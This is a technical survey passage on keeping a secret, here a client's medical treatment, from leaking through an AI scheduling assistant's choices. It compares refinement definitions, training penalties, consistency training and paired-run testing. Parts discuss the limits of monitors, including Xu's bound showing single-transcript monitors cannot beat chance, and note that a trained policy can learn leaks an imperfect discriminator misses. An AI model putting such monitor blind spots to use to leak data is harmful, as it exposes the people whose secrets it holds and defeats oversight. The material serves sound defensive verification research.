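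This definition does not rule out the telltale assistant. A scheduler may use everything that has happened so far, including secret inputs, so one scheduler for "offer either slot" picks the morning exactly when the client is in treatment. The permissive specification therefore fails the secrecy requirement even before it is refined, as Roscoe argued, and the telltale assistant is a valid refinement of it. The theorem is useful for requirements that the specification already meets under every scheduler.

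*On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (Baumann, Dam and colleagues, 2021) uses an abstract model to define what an observer may know, including secrets that the designer has decided to release. A refinement may change how the system represents data or add variables that create side channels, but it must not give the observer knowledge that the abstract model doesn't provide. The developer proves this with a condition on individual steps that compares pairs of executions at the abstract and refined levels. A refinement doesn't always preserve noninterference, because it can introduce secrets that aren't in the abstract model. The guarantee can also fail when one refined program runs after another, so the paper adds conditions that must hold before and after each program.

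*Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional — Sometimes*, by Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, adds a condition on probabilities. If two runs of the specification look the same to an observer, the implementation must produce any given observation with the same probability for both. Suppose the specification requires only that the client gets a meeting, and treats the slot as an implementation detail. An assistant that offers mornings to 90 percent of clients in treatment and 10 percent of other clients violates this condition.

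Even this condition doesn't always protect a larger system. In their example, a component's specification lets an observer learn only the length of a message. The implementation shows the observer an encrypted version, which is acceptable by itself. But it also sends the key to a neighboring component, which reveals whatever it receives, through a channel that carries only a constant in the specification. An observer who sees both the encrypted message and the key can read the message. *Hidden-Markov Program Algebra with iteration* (2011) describes a similar problem with definitions that compare only how uncertain the observer remains, and extends a stricter definition that carries over to larger programs.

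The definitions give different verdicts on three ways to refine "offer either slot":

| Definition | Always morning | Nine in ten | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Mantel | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Alur and colleagues | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Attiya and Enea | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed |
| Santen and colleagues | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

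The nine-in-ten assistant passes the first three because they consider only which offers are possible, and it can offer either slot to any client.

### Freedom for the implementer and required unpredictability

The instruction "offer either slot" may mean that the implementer can pick one, or that both must remain possible. Refsdal, Runde and Stølen, in *Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability in Sequence Diagrams*, separate these meanings in STAIRS, a method for developing systems from diagrams of the messages between their parts. The operator *alt* leaves a choice to the implementer, such as whether a cash machine returns the card before or after the money. The operator *xalt* marks alternatives that the finished system must keep, such as heads and tails in a simulated coin flip. A password generator also needs *xalt*, to rule out the earlier refinement that always picks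 the same password.

Formally, a specification with *xalt* is a set of obligations, and for each obligation the system must be able to produce at least one run that satisfies it. A refinement may narrow an obligation but not drop it. For example, a die can simulate a coin if odd numbers mean heads and even numbers mean tails. A die that shows only 1 and 6 is a valid refinement, but one that shows only 1 and 3 isn't, because it can never produce tails.

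A developer could make all four combinations of treatment and slot mandatory for the scheduling assistant. Every refinement would then satisfy generalized noninterference, but the specification would also rule out the assistant that always offers mornings, which reveals nothing.

Could a weaker set of obligations allow both constant assistants and still exclude the leaking ones? Write each run as two digits, with treatment first and the morning slot second, as before. Suppose the assistant must be able to produce at least one run from each of these sets:

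{00, 01}, {10, 11}, {00, 11}, {01, 10}

The always-morning assistant (01 and 11) and the always-afternoon assistant (00 and 10) both comply. The telltale assistant (00 and 11) doesn't, because it can produce neither run in the last set. But the half-telltale assistant (00, 01 and 11) complies. It would comply with any set of obligations that the always-morning assistant meets, because it has the same runs plus 00, and adding a permitted run never breaks an obligation. The developer can't forbid 00 without also forbidding the always-afternoon assistant.

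A developer can also specify exact probabilities. In the probabilistic version of STAIRS, each alternative comes with a set of acceptable probabilities, which a refinement may shrink but not extend. If the specification requires a 50 percent chance of a morning offer for every client, an offer reveals nothing about the treatment, but a refinement has no freedom to change that chance. A range leaves some freedom but allows a small leak. With a range of 40 to 60 percent, an assistant could offer mornings to 60 percent of clients in treatment and 40 percent of others, which reveals 0.029 bits per offer if the two groups are equally large. Exact probabilities also exclude both constant assistants, which would make appointments predictable and keep the treatment just as secret.

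### What these rules would demand of training

A programmer who refines a specification by hand can try to prove that each step is secure, but a training algorithm may make thousands of updates without a proof for any of them. Checking every update automatically wouldn't solve this, because the available rules are either too weak or too strict.

Suppose an assistant starts with a fair coin, and training gradually raises the chance of a morning offer to 99.9 percent for clients in treatment and lowers it to 0.1 percent for others. If half of all clients are in treatment, an offer now reveals 0.989 bits about whether a client is in treatment. No update has removed a possible run, so a rule that checks only which runs are possible would approve every update. If the developer makes the assistant always choose its most probable slot after training, it becomes the telltale assistant. A rule that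 requires equal probabilities would reject the first update that moved the two rates apart, even by a hundredth of a percentage point. For a network that reads the client's file, that rule would probably reject nearly every update.

The developer also has little reason to check every intermediate policy if the supplier deals only with the finished assistant, and can instead apply the rule to the training algorithm as a whole. *Maintaining Information Flow Security under Refinement and Transformation* (2006) distinguishes refinement, which needs human guidance, from a *transformation*, an executable function that turns one specification into another, and proposes a condition under which transformations keep a system secure. Training resembles a transformation, since an algorithm turns a permissive specification, a reward and some data into a policy. A proof about the algorithm would cover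 every policy it could produce.

Morgan's demon suggests that such a proof could show that nothing involved in the choice has access to the secret. This has to hold both when training settles the rule and when the policy applies it. An assistant that can't see any client's treatment may still have learned from one ill client's bookings to offer mornings. The Shadow semantics would accept that assistant, because "set v to 1" doesn't mention h. The earlier result on KL penalties is only a partial example of a proof about an algorithm, because it describes the optimal policy rather than the one training reaches.

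If the assistant has to read the client's file for other parts of its job, the developer can't rely on the chooser not knowing the secret and has to judge the finished policy. Morgan's shortcut for steps that don't mention h doesn't apply, because anything in the file may influence any of the network's outputs. The developer also needs a precise standard to compare the policy with. Unlike a program, whose shadow can be calculated, a document of principles for a language model doesn't determine what each observer may learn, so the developer has to specify that separately.

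Runde, Refsdal and Stølen describe a procedure for checking a finished system against a STAIRS specification from its runs alone. If all possible runs are known, the procedure gives a definite verdict on whether the system complies. If only some are known, the verdict may be "likely compliant" or "likely not compliant". For example, one afternoon offer to a client in treatment proves that such offers are possible, but their absence from a thousand runs doesn't prove that they are impossible. A requirement of equal probabilities is harder to check, because no finite number of runs can show that two probabilities are exactly the same, so the developer has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

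## Limiting and testing the dependence in the trained policy itself

The third way out of the dilemma is to let training pick any permitted policy and then judge that policy. The developer can limit what the policy sees, add a reward term that discourages dependence on the secret, and test the finished system by changing the secret and comparing the results.

### Withholding the secret

The simplest way to limit the dependence is to delete the medical field from the assistant's inputs, but the weekly gaps in clients' calendars would still hint at treatment. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) describes the same problem in a program that assigns shifts to employees, whose availability and past performance may reflect their health.

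Withholding the secret from the assistant can even make it harder to protect. Suppose, as before, that 80 percent of clients in treatment have a weekly gap in their calendars, compared with 10 percent of other clients, and that clients with a gap need morning appointments. An assistant that can't see who is in treatment can hide it only by offering mornings to everyone. An assistant that can see who is in treatment can instead offer mornings to all clients with a gap and to seven in nine of the clients who have no gap and aren't in treatment. Clients in treatment and other clients then both get mornings 80 percent of the time, so a supplier who sees only the slot learns nothing about whether a client is in treatment.

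A stricter form of withholding runs the assistant twice. *Deciding branching hyperproperties for real time systems* (2024) describes *secure multi-execution*, which executes each task in a "high" copy and a "low" copy. The high copy gets the private inputs. The low copy runs without them, and the observer sees only its output. A scheduling service could let the low copy write to the supplier and the high copy write reminders to the client. This guarantees noninterference for everything marked private, as long as the high copy can't delay the low one. It doubles the computation and does nothing about calendar gaps unless the developer marks those as private too.

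Information-flow control separates data more flexibly by labeling each piece, for example "client only" or "supplier may see". Anything the system computes from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels. Before the agent sends a message, an ordinary program checks the message's label and blocks the message if the label doesn't allow that recipient. The guarantee holds regardless of what the model learned in training, provided the labels are correct.

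Labels fit language models badly, because any word a model writes may depend on any word in its prompt. Once the medical note is in the prompt, everything the model writes must be labelled "client only", and the assistant can't contact the supplier at all. A designer can get around this by storing the note as a variable that the main model can pass to tools without reading it. A second model, which can't send messages, reads the note when necessary, and its answers inherit the note's label. But the main model then can't base any decision on the note, so tasks that require such a decision fail unless someone approves the release. The decision to act also needs a label. If the assistant writes to the supplier only when the note mentions dialysis, the arrival of any message reveals the dialysis.

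### A budget for what actions reveal

Cundy and Ermon leave the secret in the inputs and limit how much the actions reveal about it. They divide each situation into a sensitive part u and a non-sensitive part x, and let the policy use both to choose an action a. The training problem is to

maximize E[Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ, aₜ)] subject to I(aₜ; uₜ) < εₜ at every step t

The first expression is the expected total reward, I is mutual information, and εₜ is the budget for step t. The assumed observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and has unlimited computing power, but sees only one action and none of the situation.

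The usual way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a price. The policy is trained to maximize the *Lagrangian*

E[R] − Σₜ λₜ (I(aₜ; uₜ) − εₜ)

where R is the total reward and λₜ is the price of revealing information at step t. An outer loop searches for prices that keep the policy within its budget.

Mutual information can't simply be part of the reward for an action, because it depends on how often the policy takes that action in other situations. Cundy and Ermon therefore estimate it with a *discriminator*, a second model that learns to predict the secret from the action. The estimate is the average of

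log p(u | a) − log p(u)

where p(u | a) is the probability that the discriminator gives the true secret after seeing the action, and p(u) is the probability without the action. The policy pays for actions that make the secret easier to guess. It also pays for earlier actions that led to situations where it would have to reveal something. Calculating that second charge requires a model of how actions change the environment.

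Their first experiment shows why the penalty on earlier actions matters. An assistant connects its owner to websites for ten steps through one of four servers. The owner's IP address is the secret. The server that matches it gives a reward of 1 per step, and the others give 0.5. The assistant can also spend a step buying a VPN, after which every server gives 0.9. An assistant trained on reward alone always picks the matching server. It earns a total reward of 10 and reveals 1.38 nats per action, which is practically the whole address (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the penalty, the assistant buys the VPN first and then uses the same server every time. It earns 8.1 and reveals an average of 0.0047 nats. Always using one server without a VPN would also have kept the secret, but would have earned only 6.25 on average. Planning ahead therefore roughly halves the reward lost by keeping the secret.

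Cundy and Ermon's method worked better than a differentially private learning algorithm, which adds random noise so that nobody can infer the reward function from the result. At its highest noise level, that algorithm still revealed 0.11 nats and earned 7.5. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the algorithm was designed to protect the reward function rather than what their method protects.

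In the second experiment, an agent pushes a particle toward the center of a plane while random forces disturb it. The particle's position along one axis is secret. The trained agent corrected that position much less, so the particle drifted further away and the reward fell. The experiment also exposed a weakness in the guarantee. The discriminator relied on the assumption that the secret followed a bell curve, and its estimate of the leak fell to zero. A more flexible estimate showed the leak growing again in later steps, as the positions stopped following a bell curve. In general, an imperfect discriminator tends to underestimate the leak, and training rewards the policy for leaking in ways the discriminator does not detect.

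The third experiment used census data on 5,304 people in Washington, D.C. An agent decided each year whether to give a household food assistance, with race as the secret and income as a non-sensitive input. Without a penalty, the agent gave assistance to exactly the households below the federal poverty level. With the penalty, its decisions revealed no measurable information about race, and the final distribution of incomes changed only moderately, but the agent now decided partly at random. If one racial group is poorer, equal rates of assistance mean that some poor households go without or some better-off ones receive it. The standard proposed earlier, which ignores whatever the secret-holder has released, would avoid this if income counted as released, because giving assistance to exactly the households below the poverty level reveals nothing more about race to someone who already knows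 their incomes.

### What the observer sees over time

A budget for single actions does little to limit what an observer can learn from several. Suppose an assistant flips a coin to choose which of two slots to offer first, then offers the same slot again if the client is in treatment and the other one if not. Each offer alone carries zero bits about whether the client is in treatment, but the two together reveal it. Small leaks also add up. A budget of 0.01 bits per offer allows the slot to match the secret 56 percent of the time, and after about 190 independent offers a supplier could guess the secret with 95 percent accuracy.

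Cundy and Ermon put the possible observers in order. With τ for a whole history of actions, non-sensitive facts or secrets,

I(aₜ; uₜ) ≤ I(τₐ; uₜ) ≤ I(τₐ; τᵤ) ≤ I(τₐ, τₓ; τᵤ)

The first observer sees one action and wants to know the secret at that moment. The second sees every action, the third also wants to know the whole history of the secret, and the fourth also sees the non-sensitive facts. A limit on any of these quantities also limits those to its left. The order matters for the assistant that hid the treatment by giving extra mornings to healthy clients, which reveals nothing to a supplier who sees only the slot. But a supplier who also sees the calendar gaps knows that a client who has no gap and is offered a morning isn't in treatment.

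The fourth quantity is practical to limit because training can penalize it without a model of the environment. But it includes whatever the non-sensitive facts reveal about the secret by themselves, which the policy may be unable to change. In a test where an agent moved a delivery center toward a customer whose starting location depended on the secret, the penalty reduced this quantity by only about a fifth.

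The trained policy is guaranteed to meet the requirement only if the estimate of the leak is accurate and training reaches a policy within the budget. In practice, the method makes a low leak likely, and the developer still has to measure the trained policy's leak.

### Maximizing the observer's uncertainty

Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, reverse the roles of reward and secrecy. Among the policies that earn at least a set reward, their agent looks for the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about a secret S. They call this uncertainty *opacity* and measure it by the conditional entropy H(S | O), the number of bits about S that are still unknown after the observations O. The observer knows the policy and watches the whole run, but through imperfect sensors that show only some of what happens.

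If the agent can't influence the secret, this amounts to minimizing the leak, since

H(S | O) = H(S) − I(S; O)

and H(S) is fixed. A client's treatment is such a secret. But Shi and colleagues also consider secrets such as whether a robot ends its run in a forbidden area. The robot can then increase the observer's uncertainty by making its own destination less predictable, as well as by hiding it.

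One of their examples shows that memory can help an agent keep an observer uncertain. The agent has two steps, and in each it can wait or leave. Leaving takes it to a secret place or an ordinary one with equal probability, and a sensor has a 50% chance of detecting it at each step it spends in either place. If the agent waits once and then leaves, the sensor has only one chance to detect it, and the observer is left with 0.5 bits of uncertainty. An agent without memory can't follow this plan because it must use the same probabilities in both steps. It can leave the observer with at most about 0.41 bits, according to the formula that Shi and colleagues derive.

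To train a policy, they treat what the observer sees as the output of a *hidden Markov model*, in which hidden states produce visible signals. They compute the probability of any sequence of signals by multiplying one matrix per signal, then differentiate the product to find how each policy parameter affects the observer's uncertainty. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy and the penalty for falling short of the required reward.

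In a small grid with five sensors, a robot had to earn a reward of at least 0.3 in 12 steps. When the secret was whether it ended in certain cells, the trained policy left the observer with 0.888 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. The robot wandered between the sensors' ranges to confuse the observer, which left it less time at the goal. When the secret was which of three cells it had started from, the observer's uncertainty was 1.01 bits out of a possible 1.58, so the observer still learned about 0.57 bits. The robot couldn't reach its goal without crossing some sensor ranges. The only other test used a graph with seven states.

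Shi and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that earns the required reward, under assumptions about the policy and the size of the learning steps. That policy is only a local optimum, meaning no small change would improve it, but a quite different policy might hide more. The proof therefore guarantees the required reward but not any particular level of secrecy. A developer who needs a firm limit on the leak would have to make that limit the constraint, as Cundy and Ermon do.

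### Rewards that compare runs

Mutual information suits a single secret, but developers may have other requirements that compare runs. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, turn such requirements into rewards automatically. The developer writes the requirement in HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas begin with phrases like "for every run" and "there is a run". The method then has three steps:

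1. Replace each "there is a run" with a function that produces the required run from the runs named before it. This is called *Skolemization*.
2. Give each group of runs a score for how close it comes to meeting the requirement. For "the robots never meet", the score depends on the smallest distance between them. For "the robot eventually reaches its goal", it depends on how close the robot gets.
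3. Use the score as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

In one experiment, two robots had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding. On the map that was hardest for robots with a shield, they needed 75.2 steps on average, compared with 11.9 for those trained with Hsu and colleagues' method. But the shielded robots never collided on any map, while those trained with Hsu and colleagues' method averaged 0.53 collisions on this map and 0.25 on another. Robots with neither method averaged 0.28 and 0.19 on the same two maps, though the results varied too much to show a real difference. The paper's theorems show that an optimal policy has the highest possible probability of meeting the requirement. They don't guarantee that this probability is one, or that training will find an optimal policy.

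Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPOLE*, extend the approach to agents that each see only part of their surroundings. During training, the algorithm has access to everything. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, and an additional network predicts what the others have done. The researchers tested the method on 18 scenarios, most of them battles in the video game StarCraft II, a far more complex environment than the grids in the opacity experiments. On one of the hardest maps, agents rewarded for holding a narrow passage won up to about 60 percent of battles, compared with less than 5 percent for agents with a standard reward. The result depended on a good formula, however. When the researchers removed the part of another formula that encouraged agents to shoot, the agents won almost no battles.

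None of the tasks described so far in this line of work concerns secrecy, and the method must change to handle secrets. Both papers train a separate policy for each run in the formula, which makes sense when the runs belong to different robots. In a secrecy requirement, every run has to come from the same assistant. Otherwise, a separate policy could supply the extra run that generalized noninterference requires, and the telltale assistant would pass even though it never produces that run's combination of secret and slot.

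Observational determinism is easier to train for because it only compares pairs of runs. A developer could run the assistant twice with different medical notes and reward it when the offered slots match. But this reward also penalizes randomness that reveals nothing about the notes. Two offers from the fair-coin assistant match only half the time, while two offers from an assistant that always offers mornings match every time, so training would push the assistant toward a fixed slot.

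*Consistency training* of language models uses a similar idea. The developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. For the scheduling assistant, the two prompts could contain the same request and the same free slots but different medical notes. To avoid penalizing harmless randomness, the developer can compare the model's probabilities instead of its sampled answers. If P and Q are the distributions of its messages with each note, and half of all clients are in treatment, one message reveals at most

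¼ (KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P))

where KL is the divergence that also appears in the penalty for leaving a reference policy. Training that makes both divergences small therefore makes the leak small. Another option is to use the model's answer to a prompt without any note as the target for both versions, which trains a single model to imitate the low copy in secure multi-execution.

The bound holds only for prompts like those in training, and training rarely brings the divergences exactly to zero. So consistency training makes the assistant more likely to ignore the note but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also removes only the dependence on what differs within the pairs. If the developer changes the note but leaves the calendar as it was, the model can keep using the weekly gap in it.

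### Testing two copies side by side

*Self-composition* turns a comparison between runs of a program into a check on one run of a larger system. The tester makes two copies of the program with separate memories, gives them the same public inputs and different secrets, and treats the pair as a single program. The requirement that the two visible outputs be equal is then an ordinary trace property of the pair. One run of the paired telltale assistant contains a morning offer to the client in treatment and an afternoon offer to the other client, which is enough to show that the slot depends on the secret.

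Existing verification tools can try to prove that a conventional program's outputs match for all possible inputs. For a language model, the tester normally has to sample inputs instead, so a passed test covers only the cases tried. If the assistant is deterministic and the secret has ten possible values, nine comparisons are enough for each set of public inputs. The tester compares the output for one secret value with the output for each of the other nine, and if they all match it, they match each other.

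How much worse would it be to look at one transcript? Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an exact limit. Suppose a monitor has to approve transcripts of clean runs and block transcripts of leaks, and let its accuracy be the average of its success rates on the two. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of clean and leaking transcripts, then

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV is the total variation distance. The proof takes one line. If the monitor approves the transcripts in a set A, its accuracy is ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)), and the total variation distance is by definition the largest value that this difference can have.

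The bound quantifies premise 4. Suppose half of all clients are in treatment, and an auditor sees one run from an unknown assistant, including the client's medical status. A harmless assistant is equally likely to offer everyone mornings or everyone afternoons. A leaking one is equally likely to be the telltale assistant or its mirror image, which offers mornings to everyone not in treatment. All four combinations of status and slot are then equally likely whether the assistant is harmless or leaking, so the distance is zero and no auditor can do better than a coin flip. If the auditor knows that only the telltale assistant could be leaking, the distance is one half and the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. If the auditor can run the same assistant again with the other medical status, the accuracy is 100 percent.

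Xu tested this with language models as monitors. A server handled requests from several customers, and each response gave either the requesting customer's own stored value, such as a delivery address, or another customer's. A coin flip decided which of two similar values belonged to whom, so a single response contained no evidence of whose value it gave. The table gives the average accuracy of nine models, or six in the last row.

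| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| One transcript and a second run with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the upper right cell, the monitor had to predict the second run and compare the transcript with its prediction. The predicted value matched the real one 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, mostly because the models repeated the value they had already been given. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's best. But the bound applies to any monitor, so a better model couldn't have done more with the single transcript, though it might well close the gap between 90 and 100 percent. If the output is a time slot, a few lines of code can make the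 comparison without a language model.

The benefit of a second run varied with the task. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where the second run reverses the user's stated opinion. Single transcripts again gave about 50 percent. Executed pairs with a rule averaged 83.9 percent, but models ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it. A developer who relies on a model to compare runs should therefore test that model on the requirement being checked.

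The test pairs also have to differ only in the secret. In an early version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs by hand, and two leading language models rated all 40 types of request impossible to judge from one transcript. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Monitors could exploit this pattern, and correcting it overturned three of the study's findings. A tester could easily make a similar mistake with the scheduling assistant, for example by giving fuller calendars to the clients in treatment.

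### How many repetitions randomness requires

If the assistant chooses partly at random, as the fair coin does, getting different slots in two runs does not prove that the choice depends on the secret. A rule that reports a leak whenever two runs differ will raise false alarms as often as runs without a leak differ, which is nearly always for a language model that rephrases its answers each time. The tester has to compare how often each output occurs under different secrets instead.

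*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) sets out such a test for timing. A program passes if its probability of finishing within k steps is nearly the same for two different secrets:

|P(finished by step k with secret s₁) − P(finished by step k with secret s₂)| ≤ ε

The tester chooses the tolerance ε and estimates both probabilities from many runs. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) applies a newer tool to the same requirement. The tool detects a known flaw in the chat server GabFeed, whose login time reveals how many bits of its secret key are ones.

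Xu proves that the number of runs needed for each secret grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the smallest total variation distance that the tester wants to detect. With two possible slots, this distance is the difference between the probabilities of a morning offer under the two secrets. If those probabilities are ½ and ½ + ε, each run adds evidence in proportion to ε², so halving ε requires about four times as many runs. Comparing the observed frequencies achieves this rate, so a more sophisticated test could reduce the number of runs by at most a constant factor.

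If the tester accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real difference, the standard formula for comparing two proportions near 50 percent gives about 6.5/ε² runs per secret, where ε is the gap between the proportions. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points takes about 160 runs for each kind of client. A gap of 4 points, as between 52 and 48 percent, takes about 4,100, and a gap of 1 point takes about 65,000. The number of runs also grows with the number of possible outputs, so free text needs more runs than a choice between two slots.

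A developer can choose the tolerance based on how many offers one supplier will see. Suppose a supplier receives 20 offers for the same client, and half of all clients are in treatment. With a gap of 10 percentage points, the supplier could guess the client's status correctly about 67 percent of the time. With a gap of 4 points, this falls to about 57 percent. Testing for the smaller gap takes roughly six times as many runs, which is usually feasible for an automated assistant.
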